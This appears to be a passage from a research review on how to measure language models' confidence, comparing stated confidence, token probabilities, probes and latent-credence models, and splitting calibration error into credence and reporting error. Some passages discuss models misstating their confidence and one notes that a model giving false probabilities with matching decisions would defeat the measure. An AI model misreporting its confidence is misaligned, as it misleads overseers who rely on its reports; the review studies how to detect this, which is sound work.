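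The prompt also changed which measure did better. The AUROC of token probability, which reflects how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. On average, stated confidence was therefore better in the first comparison and worse in the second. The better measure switched in eight of the 20 settings by AUROC and in eight by ECE, counting only statistically clear switches. Changing the prompt moved the difference between the measures by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC, about as much as the original differences of 0.304 and 0.145.

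Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. After a bare question, a model might be more likely to begin a full sentence than to give just a name. The low probability of a short answer would then partly reflect the model's style. Asking for a stated probability changed the level but hardly affected the ranking. Kim and Kang found similar shifts in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

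They recommend using the original prompt when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it. This makes sense for predicting errors, but the original prompt also raises the score of whichever answer the model happened to generate from it. Kim and Kang compared that answer with the one the same model gave when asked only for a short guess. The first answer scored 0.187 higher than the second in the original prompt, but the two scored almost the same after the bare question. The score in the original prompt is therefore not a neutral measure of how much more credence the model has in one answer than in another.

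Stated confidence also depended on wording. When the researchers supplied two correct forms of a trivia answer, such as a person's usual name and a listed alias, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence on average. If the models recognised the two names as equivalent, their credence should have been the same for both. But a model could reasonably doubt that an unfamiliar alias refers to the right person, so some of the difference may reflect how well it knows the alias.

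### Comparisons based on right answers

Other studies compare the measures by how well each predicts which answers are right. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five measures on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families: trained probes, the probability of a whole text, stated confidence, consistency among samples, and the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a statement is true or whether it knows the answer.

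Probes were the most reliable overall. Only the stated confidence of one Mistral model came close to them at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Most other methods performed near or below chance at predicting from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. But as Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge, only the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Predicting correctness better also doesn't make probes better measures of credence.

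Paraphrasing a statement barely changed the probes' readings for many facts, but for some the standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahaut and colleagues expected stated confidence to catch up with probes as models improved at following instructions. Later forecasting experiments by Sarfati and colleagues give mixed support, since stated confidence matched the probe's discrimination in one model but not in two others.

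Stated confidence and token probability also disagree in models that interpret images. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two models with about 2 billion parameters 100 food photographs and four possible labels for each, then repeated the test with blur, compression, glare, low light, rotation and reduced resolution, each at three strengths. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. The AUROC of its stated confidence was usually near chance, while the AUROC of token probability was above 0.9 in most conditions.

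Some of those figures depend on very few errors. Qwen2-VL got only one of the unaltered photographs wrong (99% accuracy), so its AUROCs of 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability depend on that one answer. The evidence is better for strong motion blur, strongly reduced resolution and moderate low light, where the model made seven or eight errors. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.61 under those conditions, and token probability had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a usable confidence, and its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Qwen2-VL's did.

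On the darkest photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06, so both stayed high. Ferdous calls this a failure of both signals, and they did fail as guides to whether an answer was correct. But both could still be accurate measures of credence if the model strongly believed its wrong answers.

### What is known for frontier models

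None of these studies compares all four readouts in one frontier model. Outside researchers can't run probes on closed models and often can't see their token probabilities. So most of the evidence is about what the models state, whether they repeat an answer and when they abstain.

Stated confidence seems more stable in some newer models than in the small Qwen models. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash how confident they were in 99 fixed answers, wording the question in different ways that kept its meaning. Rewording changed the stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that stated confidence varied less with wording in larger models.

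DeepSeek is another case in which the level of confidence changed much more than the ranking of answers. The confidence it stated along with its answers was close to its success rate, with an ECE of 0.029. When asked in a second prompt for the probability that each answer was correct, it gave an average of 0.776, although 90.9% of the answers were right. Both reports separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.920. An evaluator who took the second report as the model's credence would conclude that it had exaggerated its confidence in the first.

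Calibration has improved in some model families, but it still varies with the task. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify the author's age from written answers. Claude Fable 5 was correct slightly more often when it was more confident, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were correct less often. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear relationship. Cacioli had earlier classified stated confidence as invalid in all seven frontier models tested. These studies compare stated confidence with accuracy, so they don't show whether it matches the models' credence.

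The best measure for ranking answers also depends on the kind of model. Kumaran found that recalibrated token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in four models that answered without reasoning. In two models that reasoned first, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. This is probably because the token probability of a final answer reflects little of the uncertainty in the reasoning before it.

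The clearest disagreements about decisions run in the opposite direction from those in the small Qwen models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is then worthwhile when credence is at least

λ / (1 + λ),

which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. On very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67. Its decisions matched the ones its stated confidence favoured in only 25.6% of cases, because it kept answering when it should have abstained. Gemini 3 Flash's decisions matched in 40.3% of cases.

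Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, so the experiment can't show whether stated confidence reflects credence or readiness to commit to an answer. Wang and colleagues allow that a model's actual credence may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. But answering at a penalty of 100 is justified only if that credence is at least 0.99. The models more likely took little account of the penalty, in which case their decisions are poor evidence of any credence.

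## Can one latent credence account for a model's varied responses?

When two readouts disagree, they may measure different things or both be noisy measures of the same thing. Smolin and Wilder tried to find out which. They treated all of a model's responses to a case as noisy evidence of a single unobserved number, the model's latent credence, and tested how well it predicts responses the observer hasn't seen.

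### From one number to many responses

Take a patient who may have kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that a language model has a latent credence z, between 0 and 1, that the patient is ill. They model each yes-or-no choice as

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where a = 1 means that the model acts as one would if the illness were likely, for example by recommending a test, and logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). Each prompt has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to choose either option when logit(z) = −α/β, so this point is its decision threshold for that prompt. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the threshold is one third. The model then recommends the test with probability 0.8 when z is 0.5 and with probability 0.2 when z is 0.2. A larger β with the same threshold makes the choice more predictable on either side of it.

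When a prompt asks for a probability, the stated number follows a beta distribution with mean z and standard deviation √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)), where φ measures precision. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the model will often state 0.2 or 0.4.

Smolin and Wilder also assume that the responses are independent once z is fixed, so any correlation between them must come from z. An observer can then infer z from the responses. Suppose z is either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal chances, and the prompts have the values of α and β given above. After one recommendation to test, the probability that z is 0.5 rises to 0.8. After a second, in response to another prompt, it rises to 0.94, and the observer should assign probability 0.76 to a third.

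### Why z needs restrictions

If responses can depend on z in any way, one number could encode any behaviour. If a model answers 13 yes-or-no prompts, z could be a decimal such as 0.1011001110100, where the first digit gives the first answer, the second digit the second, and so on. This z would reproduce every answer but wouldn't be a degree of belief in anything.

Predicting unseen responses doesn't solve this problem by itself. A model that recommended a test whenever it stated an even-numbered percentage would be perfectly predictable, but its choices would not depend on how likely the illness was. More generally, Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour can be explained by sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

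If β must be positive, a higher z always makes the model more likely to act, which excludes the decimal code and the even-number rule. The restrictions follow the two conditions that Yamin and colleagues derived for reports and choices.

Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions. One let the probability of acting rise with z along a more flexible curve, and another gave each case two latent numbers instead of one. Neither predicted responses detectably better in any of the three domains they studied. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that Gemma 4's abstentions draw on two internal signals. One of those signals was tied to token probability, which Smolin and Wilder didn't measure, and a second signal need not improve predictions much.

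### Sixteen prompts per case

The experiment covered 500 cases in each domain. In the medical domain, models judged whether patients from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, using facts such as age, blood pressure history and body mass index. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read descriptions of social science experiments and judged whether the average response would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

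For each case, three prompts asked how likely the event was: one for a number, one for a range of probabilities, and one for a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each:

| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent cost of a missed case |
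|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times that of a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times |

An agent that maximises its expected score should make the same choice across each row.

The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and included no Claude or Gemini model. Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters separately for each model and domain, then made predictions for the held-out fifth of the cases. They kept only cases in which software could read all 16 responses, which excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

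The procedure estimates z from the model's reports and choices, without using the correct answers. This distinguishes z from the output of a probe trained on correctness, which estimates how often the model is right. A consistently overconfident model can therefore have a high z for events that rarely happen. A model's reports and choices can agree with each other without tracking the truth, as they often did in Kumaran's experiment on later abstention.

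### How well the number predicts

In the main test, the observer inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the judgements. Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to responses with more than two values. A concordance of 0.9 means that when a model accepts a bet on one patient and declines the same bet on another, the observer gives acceptance a higher probability for the first patient 90% of the time.

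For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the responses. Less capable models did much worse. Their choices usually moved in the expected direction as z rose, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

A harder test required predictions for kinds of prompts or domains that were missing from the training data. Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all prompts with a stated or implied threshold τ:

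logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

With α = 0, β = 2 and a latent credence of z = 0.3, the model should act with probability 0.94 at a 10% threshold and 0.42 at a 33.3% threshold. The observer could fit the formula to two of the three framings and predict choices in the third, or do the same across the three domains. For the most capable models, AUROCs were close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60 to 80% of the variance, even when both the framing and the domain were new.

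When the observer infers z from decisions, transfer between framings is limited evidence for a single latent credence. An observer that has seen a model's choice at a 20% threshold predicts its choice on an equivalent bet about the same patient, which mainly tests whether rewording changes the choice. Still, Pal and colleagues did not find this kind of consistency when they compared models' probabilities with their bets. Transfer between domains is stronger evidence, because the observer has to apply a rule learned from patients and survey experiments to the game Werewolf. Its predictions for Werewolf explained less of the variance when it inferred z from probability judgements instead.

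For the best models, a single stated probability did almost as well as all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder compared how far each method's concordance exceeded the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the stated probability had a concordance of 0.87 and the full set had 0.90, the ratio would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. The actual ratio was above 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones. So a stated probability from a capable model can be a good measure of its latent credence, at least when the model is told to reason first, as it was in all 16 prompts.

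Every model failed Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test, perhaps because single reports are noisy. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the inferred z instead of the report. They checked whether decisions and outcomes were still linked among cases with the same z. For highly capable models, the average absolute covariance between the two was less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. This test was somewhat easy to pass because they inferred z from all 16 responses, including the decision they were testing.

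### When a choice is called a bet

The fitted thresholds show whether a model applies the rule in the prompt. A model told to act when the probability is at least 20% should have a fitted threshold near 0.2, even when the prompt instead describes an equivalent bet or equivalent costs. Smolin and Wilder plotted thresholds for three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions more closely than Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B. Weaker models often required a higher latent credence to act when the prompt called the action a bet.

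A model that states 60% and refuses a bet at 2:1 odds may still have a latent credence that predicts both responses. The model might be averse to risk, or it might apply its own threshold for accepting bets instead of calculating the one the odds imply. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models don't hold their degrees of belief directly as probabilities. They could be right, but an evaluator would then have to estimate a model's threshold for accepting bets from many other cases.

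A model can also respond too weakly to a stated threshold. In Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment, a one-percentage-point rise in Gemma 3 27B's token probability offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the instructed threshold.

### Same patient, different reasoning

To see whether a latent credence belongs to a model or to a single instance, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about how likely the event was in each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 stated probabilities per case.

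They split the variance for each case into a part between pieces of reasoning and a part within them:

share due to reasoning = between / (between + within).

Differences between pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the stated probabilities, and variation after the same reasoning accounted for the rest. If the stated probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 0.10, each source alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07.

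The prompt for the initial reasoning neither asked for a number nor forbade one. If a model wrote "about 20%" in its reasoning, later responses may have just repeated it. The variation that remained after shared reasoning isn't necessarily random noise in the report either, because the second prompt again told the model to reason first. The wording of the request can also affect the reported confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which a second pass read identical reasoning and gave different confidence scores depending on its instructions.

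In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 responses after each one. They predicted decisions from probability judgements, and probability judgements from decisions, using responses that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions usually remained somewhat accurate when the reasoning differed, so instances of one model tend to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the responses followed the same reasoning.

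This supports measuring an instance's credence with its own reasoning still in context. Doing so may matter more in longer conversations, since Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that a model's beliefs can shift without notice as text builds up.

The results don't establish what kind of entity holds the credence. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the view that it is the instance a strong candidate, along with two views that tie a mind to a persona. Smolin and Wilder varied the reasoning but not the persona, so their data don't distinguish between these views.

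### Equal credences can respond differently to evidence

A latent credence describes a model's view of a case at one moment but doesn't determine how that view will change. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If both started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, each now has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. After each sees one more head, the first person's credence rises to 0.60 and the second person's to only 0.51.

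In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly language models hold on to such estimates. They gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. They calculated how many new tosses carried as much weight as the old estimate. For 64 original tosses, the number should be 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for lists and from 9 to 151 for summaries. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts, the number was between 58 and 67.

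Two instances with a latent credence of 0.5 can therefore diverge after reading the same new evidence. This doesn't make a statement of 50% dishonest in either instance, but it means an evaluator can't measure z once and assume that the measurement stays valid, or that z changes predictably, later in the conversation.

### Explanations without a credence

A single number, z, might predict a model's responses because it reflects features of the case rather than anything the model believes. For example, if every response depended on the patient's age, z could be little more than a rescaled age.

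In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple summary of each case, a weighted sum of the differences between the ratings, predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. The attribute that the models said mattered most matched the one identified by the weighted sum only 61.0% of the time.

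A single summary of a question can also account for much of the variation between different models' responses. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in a set. On factual questions, one scale of difficulty captured most of the variation in their responses, with each model having its own threshold for saying yes. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's model, except that the responses come from different language models rather than different prompts. Moran and Whiting also found that a model's judgement about whether it could answer predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted that model's own.

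Two doctors who read the same chart may reach similar credences, so models could share a scale and still have credences of their own. Good predictions aren't enough to show that they do. Smolin and Wilder could check how much of z is specific to each model by inferring it from one model's responses and using it to predict another's.

The branching experiment provides some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The patient was the same in every branch, so differences in age could not explain why stated probabilities and decisions moved together. The randomly sampled reasoning caused this, either directly or through an internal state it produced. The experiment can't separate these two routes, because a sentence such as "this patient is probably healthy" could influence each response directly.

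Researchers can also look for a common cause by changing a model and observing several kinds of response. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training ten models on immediate reactions written from one core belief also shifted other kinds of choices towards that belief. When the models took on roles outside the training, the shift was 44 to 88% of its original size. These results suggest that a common belief-like factor can cause many responses, but they concern broad outlooks rather than a credence of 0.7 in a particular claim.

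### A scale set by the model's own reports

Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the latent credence, z, by requiring stated probabilities to equal z on average. This makes z a poor direct test of exaggeration. If a model has a credence of 0.3 in a group of cases and consistently states 0.6, the procedure will give those cases a z of about 0.6, and the stated probabilities will seem honest.

The exaggeration could still show up in the decisions. If the model follows an instruction to act at 33.3% or above, it will decline in these cases, and its fitted threshold will be above 0.6 instead of near 0.33. This should happen in all three framings, but weaker models had higher thresholds only for bets, so those thresholds look more like caution about betting than exaggerated probabilities.

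GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds suggest that it did not greatly exaggerate low probabilities, provided it followed the instructions. They are much weaker evidence about high probabilities, because no instructed threshold was above 33.3%. Models with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 should make the same choice at every instructed threshold.

The models also had no evident reason to misreport their credence. If a model gave false probabilities and made decisions consistent with them, z would measure the credence it was pretending to have.

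### Why the small models looked so different

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, small Qwen models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their choices. Capability probably explains part of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder's results, since Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also much less predictable. But the tasks also differed. Ghosh and colleagues asked models factual and mathematical questions, then how sure they were of the answers they had recalled or worked out. Smolin and Wilder asked about external events and supplied the evidence in the prompt. A model can combine a patient's age and medical history into a consistent judgement without being able to tell whether its memory of a film director is reliable.

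A more capable model doesn't necessarily state a useful confidence, even when the evidence is in front of it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, where models judged authors' ages from their writing, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88.0 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The average differed far more between models, from 62.4 to 88.3, so stated confidence was more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was right. Confidence that varies so little from case to case would also give an observer very little information about a latent credence.

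## Can the error in a stated confidence be split into credence error and reporting error?

A model states 0.90 on a batch of questions and gets 60% of them right. Its stated confidence is 0.30 too high, and an evaluator can say so without knowing its credence. A developer who wants to fix the model also needs to know whether it misjudges its answers or misreports its judgement. If s is the stated confidence, c the credence and p the success rate, then

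s − p = (s − c) + (c − p),

where s − c is the reporting error and c − p is the credence error. The equation holds whatever number one puts in for c, so it can't help anyone find the right one. Suppose the model's answer frequency on these questions is 0.85 and a probe gives 0.62:

| Readout taken as the credence | c | Reporting error | Credence error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
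| Probe | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The total error in the stated confidence is fixed, but its split into credence error and reporting error depends on how credence is measured. When measured by answer frequency, the model's credence is far too high and its stated confidence is close to that credence, so most of the error is credence error. The probe instead gives a credence that matches the model's accuracy well but is lower than its stated confidence, so most of the error is reporting error.

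Published gaps are large enough that the choice of how to measure credence matters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above average token probability. If a model's stated confidence were 70 points above its accuracy and 40 above its token probability, an evaluator who took token probability as credence would attribute 40 points to reporting error and 30 to credence error. Kim and Kang's experiments suggest that changing only the prompt used to measure token probability could change these shares a great deal.

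### Squared errors, absolute errors and ECE

Most scores use squared or absolute errors, which don't split so neatly. Squaring the equation gives

(s − p)² = (s − c)² + (c − p)² + 2(s − c)(c − p).

With answer frequency as the credence, the squared reporting error is 0.0025, the squared credence error is 0.0625 and the cross term is 0.025, which add up to 0.09. The cross term is ten times the squared reporting error and can't be assigned to either source. It is positive when the two errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. For a model with a credence of 0.9 that states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the terms are 0.09, 0.09 and −0.18.

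Researchers usually score individual answers, with an outcome y of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many answers, the equation becomes

E(s − y)² = E(s − c)² + E(c − y)² + 2E[(s − c)(c − y)].

The left side is the Brier score of the stated confidence, and E(c − y)² is the Brier score of the credence. The cross term vanishes if

E[y given s and c] = c,

which means that among answers with the same stated confidence and the same credence, the share of right answers equals the credence. Within any such group, s − c is constant and c − y averages zero, so their product averages zero too.

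This condition requires the stated confidence to carry no information about the outcome beyond what the credence carries. Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test requires the same of a model's actions. The condition also requires the credence to be calibrated, which is a problem for splitting the error because a calibrated credence has no credence error. The term E(c − y)² then measures only the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the credence is calibrated. The cross term can also be zero in other cases, for example when reporting errors average zero and are unrelated to credence errors, but an evaluator can't check that without knowing c.

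ECE can't be split into credence error and reporting error by simple addition, even when the condition holds. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in half of its answers and 0.5 in the rest, is right at exactly those rates, and states 0.7 every time. The Brier score of its statements is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from misreporting and 0.17 from the credence. ECE is zero for both the credence and the statements, because the model is right 70% of the time overall, even though every statement is 0.2 away from the credence. The statements no longer show which answers are more likely to be right, but ECE misses this loss because it measures only reliability, as Ghosh and colleagues point out.

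For absolute errors there is only an inequality,

|s − p| ≤ |s − c| + |c − p|.

If a model states 0.6, has a credence of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time, its credence error and reporting error are each 0.3 in absolute value, but they cancel and the total error is zero. A claim that misreporting causes, say, two thirds of a model's ECE therefore has no clear meaning without a further rule for dividing the ECE between the two errors.

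### Readouts that remove the credence error in advance

A probe trained on correctness learns to predict the success rate, so c − p is close to zero on average. In the opening example, nearly all of s − p would therefore count as reporting error, almost regardless of the model's credence. Recalibrating a token probability has the same effect. If the raw value is 0.85 on questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, recalibration replaces 0.85 with 0.60, and the original miscalibration is then counted as reporting error.

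Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe and Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe both have this problem. In a base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated with accuracy at 0.80, but the correlation would be just as high if the model's credence ignored the information the probe uses. Yamin and colleagues object to supervised probes in general because the labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to interpret a probe's output as the model's own belief.

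If we fit the readout to the stated confidence, we make the opposite mistake. The measured reporting error vanishes, and we attribute the whole error to the credence.

### Noise that looks like dishonesty

Suppose a readout gives c + e, where e is random noise that averages zero and is independent of everything else. The measured reporting error is then

E(s − c − e)² = E(s − c)² + Var(e).

If a model overstates every credence by 0.05 and the noise in the measured credences has a standard deviation of 0.10, the measured mean squared reporting error is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. Its square root is 0.11, more than twice the true error of 0.05, and an honest model would seem to be off by 0.10. The noise also adds its variance to the measured credence error. The cross term falls by twice the variance, so the total stays the same and can't be used to detect the noise.

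An evaluator can remove this inflation by measuring the credence twice, for example from two separate batches of sampled answers. If the noise in the two readings c₁ and c₂ is independent, the average of (s − c₁)(s − c₂) estimates the true squared reporting error without the added variance. Measuring twice doesn't remove an error that both readings share, such as the inflated frequency of a model that always gives its best guess.

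Dixon separates random and lasting errors with a related identity. For R repeated readings z of one case, with average z̄ and a reference value θ,

(1/R) Σ (z − θ)² = (1/R) Σ (z − z̄)² + (z̄ − θ)².

The first term on the right is variation between repeated measurements, and the last is what Dixon calls stable recovery error, which remains however many measurements are averaged. He applies the identity to log ratios of probabilities, but it also holds for the probabilities themselves. Readings of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 with a reference value of 0.60 have a mean squared error of 0.069, of which 0.007 is variation and 0.0625 is stable error.

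In Dixon's experiments, the reference value is the probability supported by the evidence. An evaluator can therefore use his identity to calculate how much of the error is noise, but not to divide the rest between the model's credence and the readout.

### Response error in human judgement

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people's stated probabilities. Some studies started from the objective probability of an event and averaged people's judgements of it. These generally found the judgements too moderate, which suggests underconfidence. Others started from the judgement, counted how often people were right, and found overconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. It explains this with a model in which random error perturbs a person's true judgements.

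Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in half of a set of claims and 0.2 in the rest, and both credences are perfectly calibrated. One time in five, she slips and reports the other number. Of the claims she reports at 0.8, four fifths really have a credence of 0.8 and one fifth have 0.2, so the share that are true is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

She seems overconfident by 0.12. But her reports on the claims with an 80% chance of being true also average 0.68, which makes her seem underconfident by 0.12. Her credence error is zero for every claim, so the whole discrepancy comes from her reports. Yet she doesn't tend to exaggerate, since her reports and her credences both average 0.5.

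When a language model states 90% confidence in its answers but only 70% of them are right, part of the gap may come from noise in its statements. Budescu and colleagues (1997) devised a way to check this for people, by estimating how much overconfidence a perfectly calibrated judge would show if their responses contained random error. In their own study, they found clearly more overconfidence than that, so noise explained only part of it.

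The general model behind this work doesn't split the error in the way a test of honesty requires. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, write it as

R = g(X, E),

where R is the reported probability, X the person's underlying confidence and E random error. That error can arise when people form an opinion or when they turn it into a number, and one term covers both. For the belief-relative standard, a slip in forming an opinion changes the credence, whereas a slip in reporting it makes the statement inaccurate.

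Ariely and colleagues also explain that if estimates share the same underlying confidence and differ only by random error, averaging removes the scatter but doesn't guarantee better calibration. They add that if judges draw on different information, their average becomes much better at separating true claims from false ones, but also becomes underconfident. An evaluator can therefore average one model's repeated statements to find its typical report. Averaging several models' statements pools what they know, so it doesn't measure any one model's credence. Even repeats of one model may not share an underlying confidence, because the reasoning before each report may change the credence itself.

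### Several readouts and a latent variable

One way to identify the split is to collect several readouts and infer the credence they have in common. Suppose each readout has its own offset b, its own sensitivity λ to the credence, and independent noise:

readout = b + λc + e.

With three readouts, their covariances show how much of each one's variation comes from the credence. For the first readout, that part is

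λ₁² Var(c) = Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / Cov(2,3).

If the covariances are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, this equals 0.02. If the first readout's total variance is 0.03, a third of it is noise. The method corrects the inflation described above if the noise is independent.

Covariances between readouts can't determine the offsets. Suppose three readouts average 0.90, 0.85 and 0.62. The credence may average 0.90, in which case the other two readouts are too low, or 0.62, in which case the first two are too high. The covariances are the same either way. To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to assume that at least one readout matches the credence on average. Smolin and Wilder assumed this of the stated probabilities, which means assuming that the average reporting error is zero.

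Adding readouts that share an error can make the estimate of credence worse. If a best-guess policy pushed both answer frequency and P(True) towards 1, the latent variable would follow those two, and an accurate third readout would appear to be wrong. A latent variable can show how closely stated confidence follows credence from case to case, but judging whether a stated confidence of 0.90 is too high also requires an assumption about the scale.

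### Changing the report and leaving the rest alone

Another strategy is to change what a model states without changing its credence. If the credence c stays the same while the stated confidence moves from s₁ to s₂, at least one of the two statements must differ from c by |s₁ − s₂| / 2 or more. This gives a lower limit on misreporting without any readout of c, but the evaluator has to show that the credence stayed the same.

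*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a training experiment that comes fairly close to separating the two errors. Calibration training lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 0.869 to 0.403, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. If the model's average credence was the same before and after training, it misreported that credence by at least 0.233 on one of the two occasions. The paper's analysis suggests that training mainly sharpened the late step from hidden states to confidence outputs, which is evidence that the model's reporting changed. But its credence could also have changed, since a model can become less sure of an answer and still give it. Comparing the model's bets or abstentions before and after training would be a better check of whether credence changed.

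Changing the tone of a prompt is an easier intervention. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tone can raise stated confidence without making it agree better with confidence computed from the model's logits. Asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities also doesn't by itself make its statements track them. These findings suggest that wording affects stated confidence separately from internal confidence, but internal confidence could also have changed without the agreement between them improving.

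Steering experiments show how hard it is to change only the report. Miao and Ungar steered a model's stated confidence in one run and had it solve the problem in another. The steering therefore could not affect its answers, but this design doesn't show what the model's credence was in the steered run. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in a single steered response, larger changes in stated confidence came with larger drops in accuracy. Kumaran found that steering Gemma 4 along the direction specific to stated confidence also changed abstention.

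Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, compared such effects in three models with 32 billion parameters. These models often reach an answer, write something like "Wait", and check it again. In 84 to 89% of the responses, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed that answer five to nine times. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after such proposals and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built one steering vector from proposals with high and low ratings, and another from final proposals and those that the model went on to reconsider. They then measured how far the outputs moved between negative and positive steering:

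| Model | Source of the steering vector | Change in probability of backtracking | Change in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Stated confidence | 0.585 | 4.717 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment to an answer | 0.556 | 1.080 |
| Qwen 3 | Stated confidence | 0.645 | 4.286 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment to an answer | 0.641 | 1.222 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Stated confidence | 0.744 | 6.089 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Commitment to an answer | 0.814 | 0.563 |

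The vector built from stated confidence changed backtracking about as much as the vector built from commitment did, so it doesn't act on the report alone. It may have altered a credence that governs both outputs, or it may combine several influences. The commitment vector changed behaviour strongly and the report only a little, which is nearly the opposite of what the strategy requires. This suggests that a model's tendency to recheck an answer depends partly on something other than the confidence it states, so a change in backtracking isn't sure evidence of a change in credence. Cheng and colleagues selected the best vector and layer separately for each output, so the two figures in the same row may come from different interventions.

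### Credences planted by evidence

Researchers can also try to set a credence instead of discovering it. A model that sees a coin land heads h times in n tosses, and starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, should have a credence in heads on the next toss of

(1 + h) / (2 + n).

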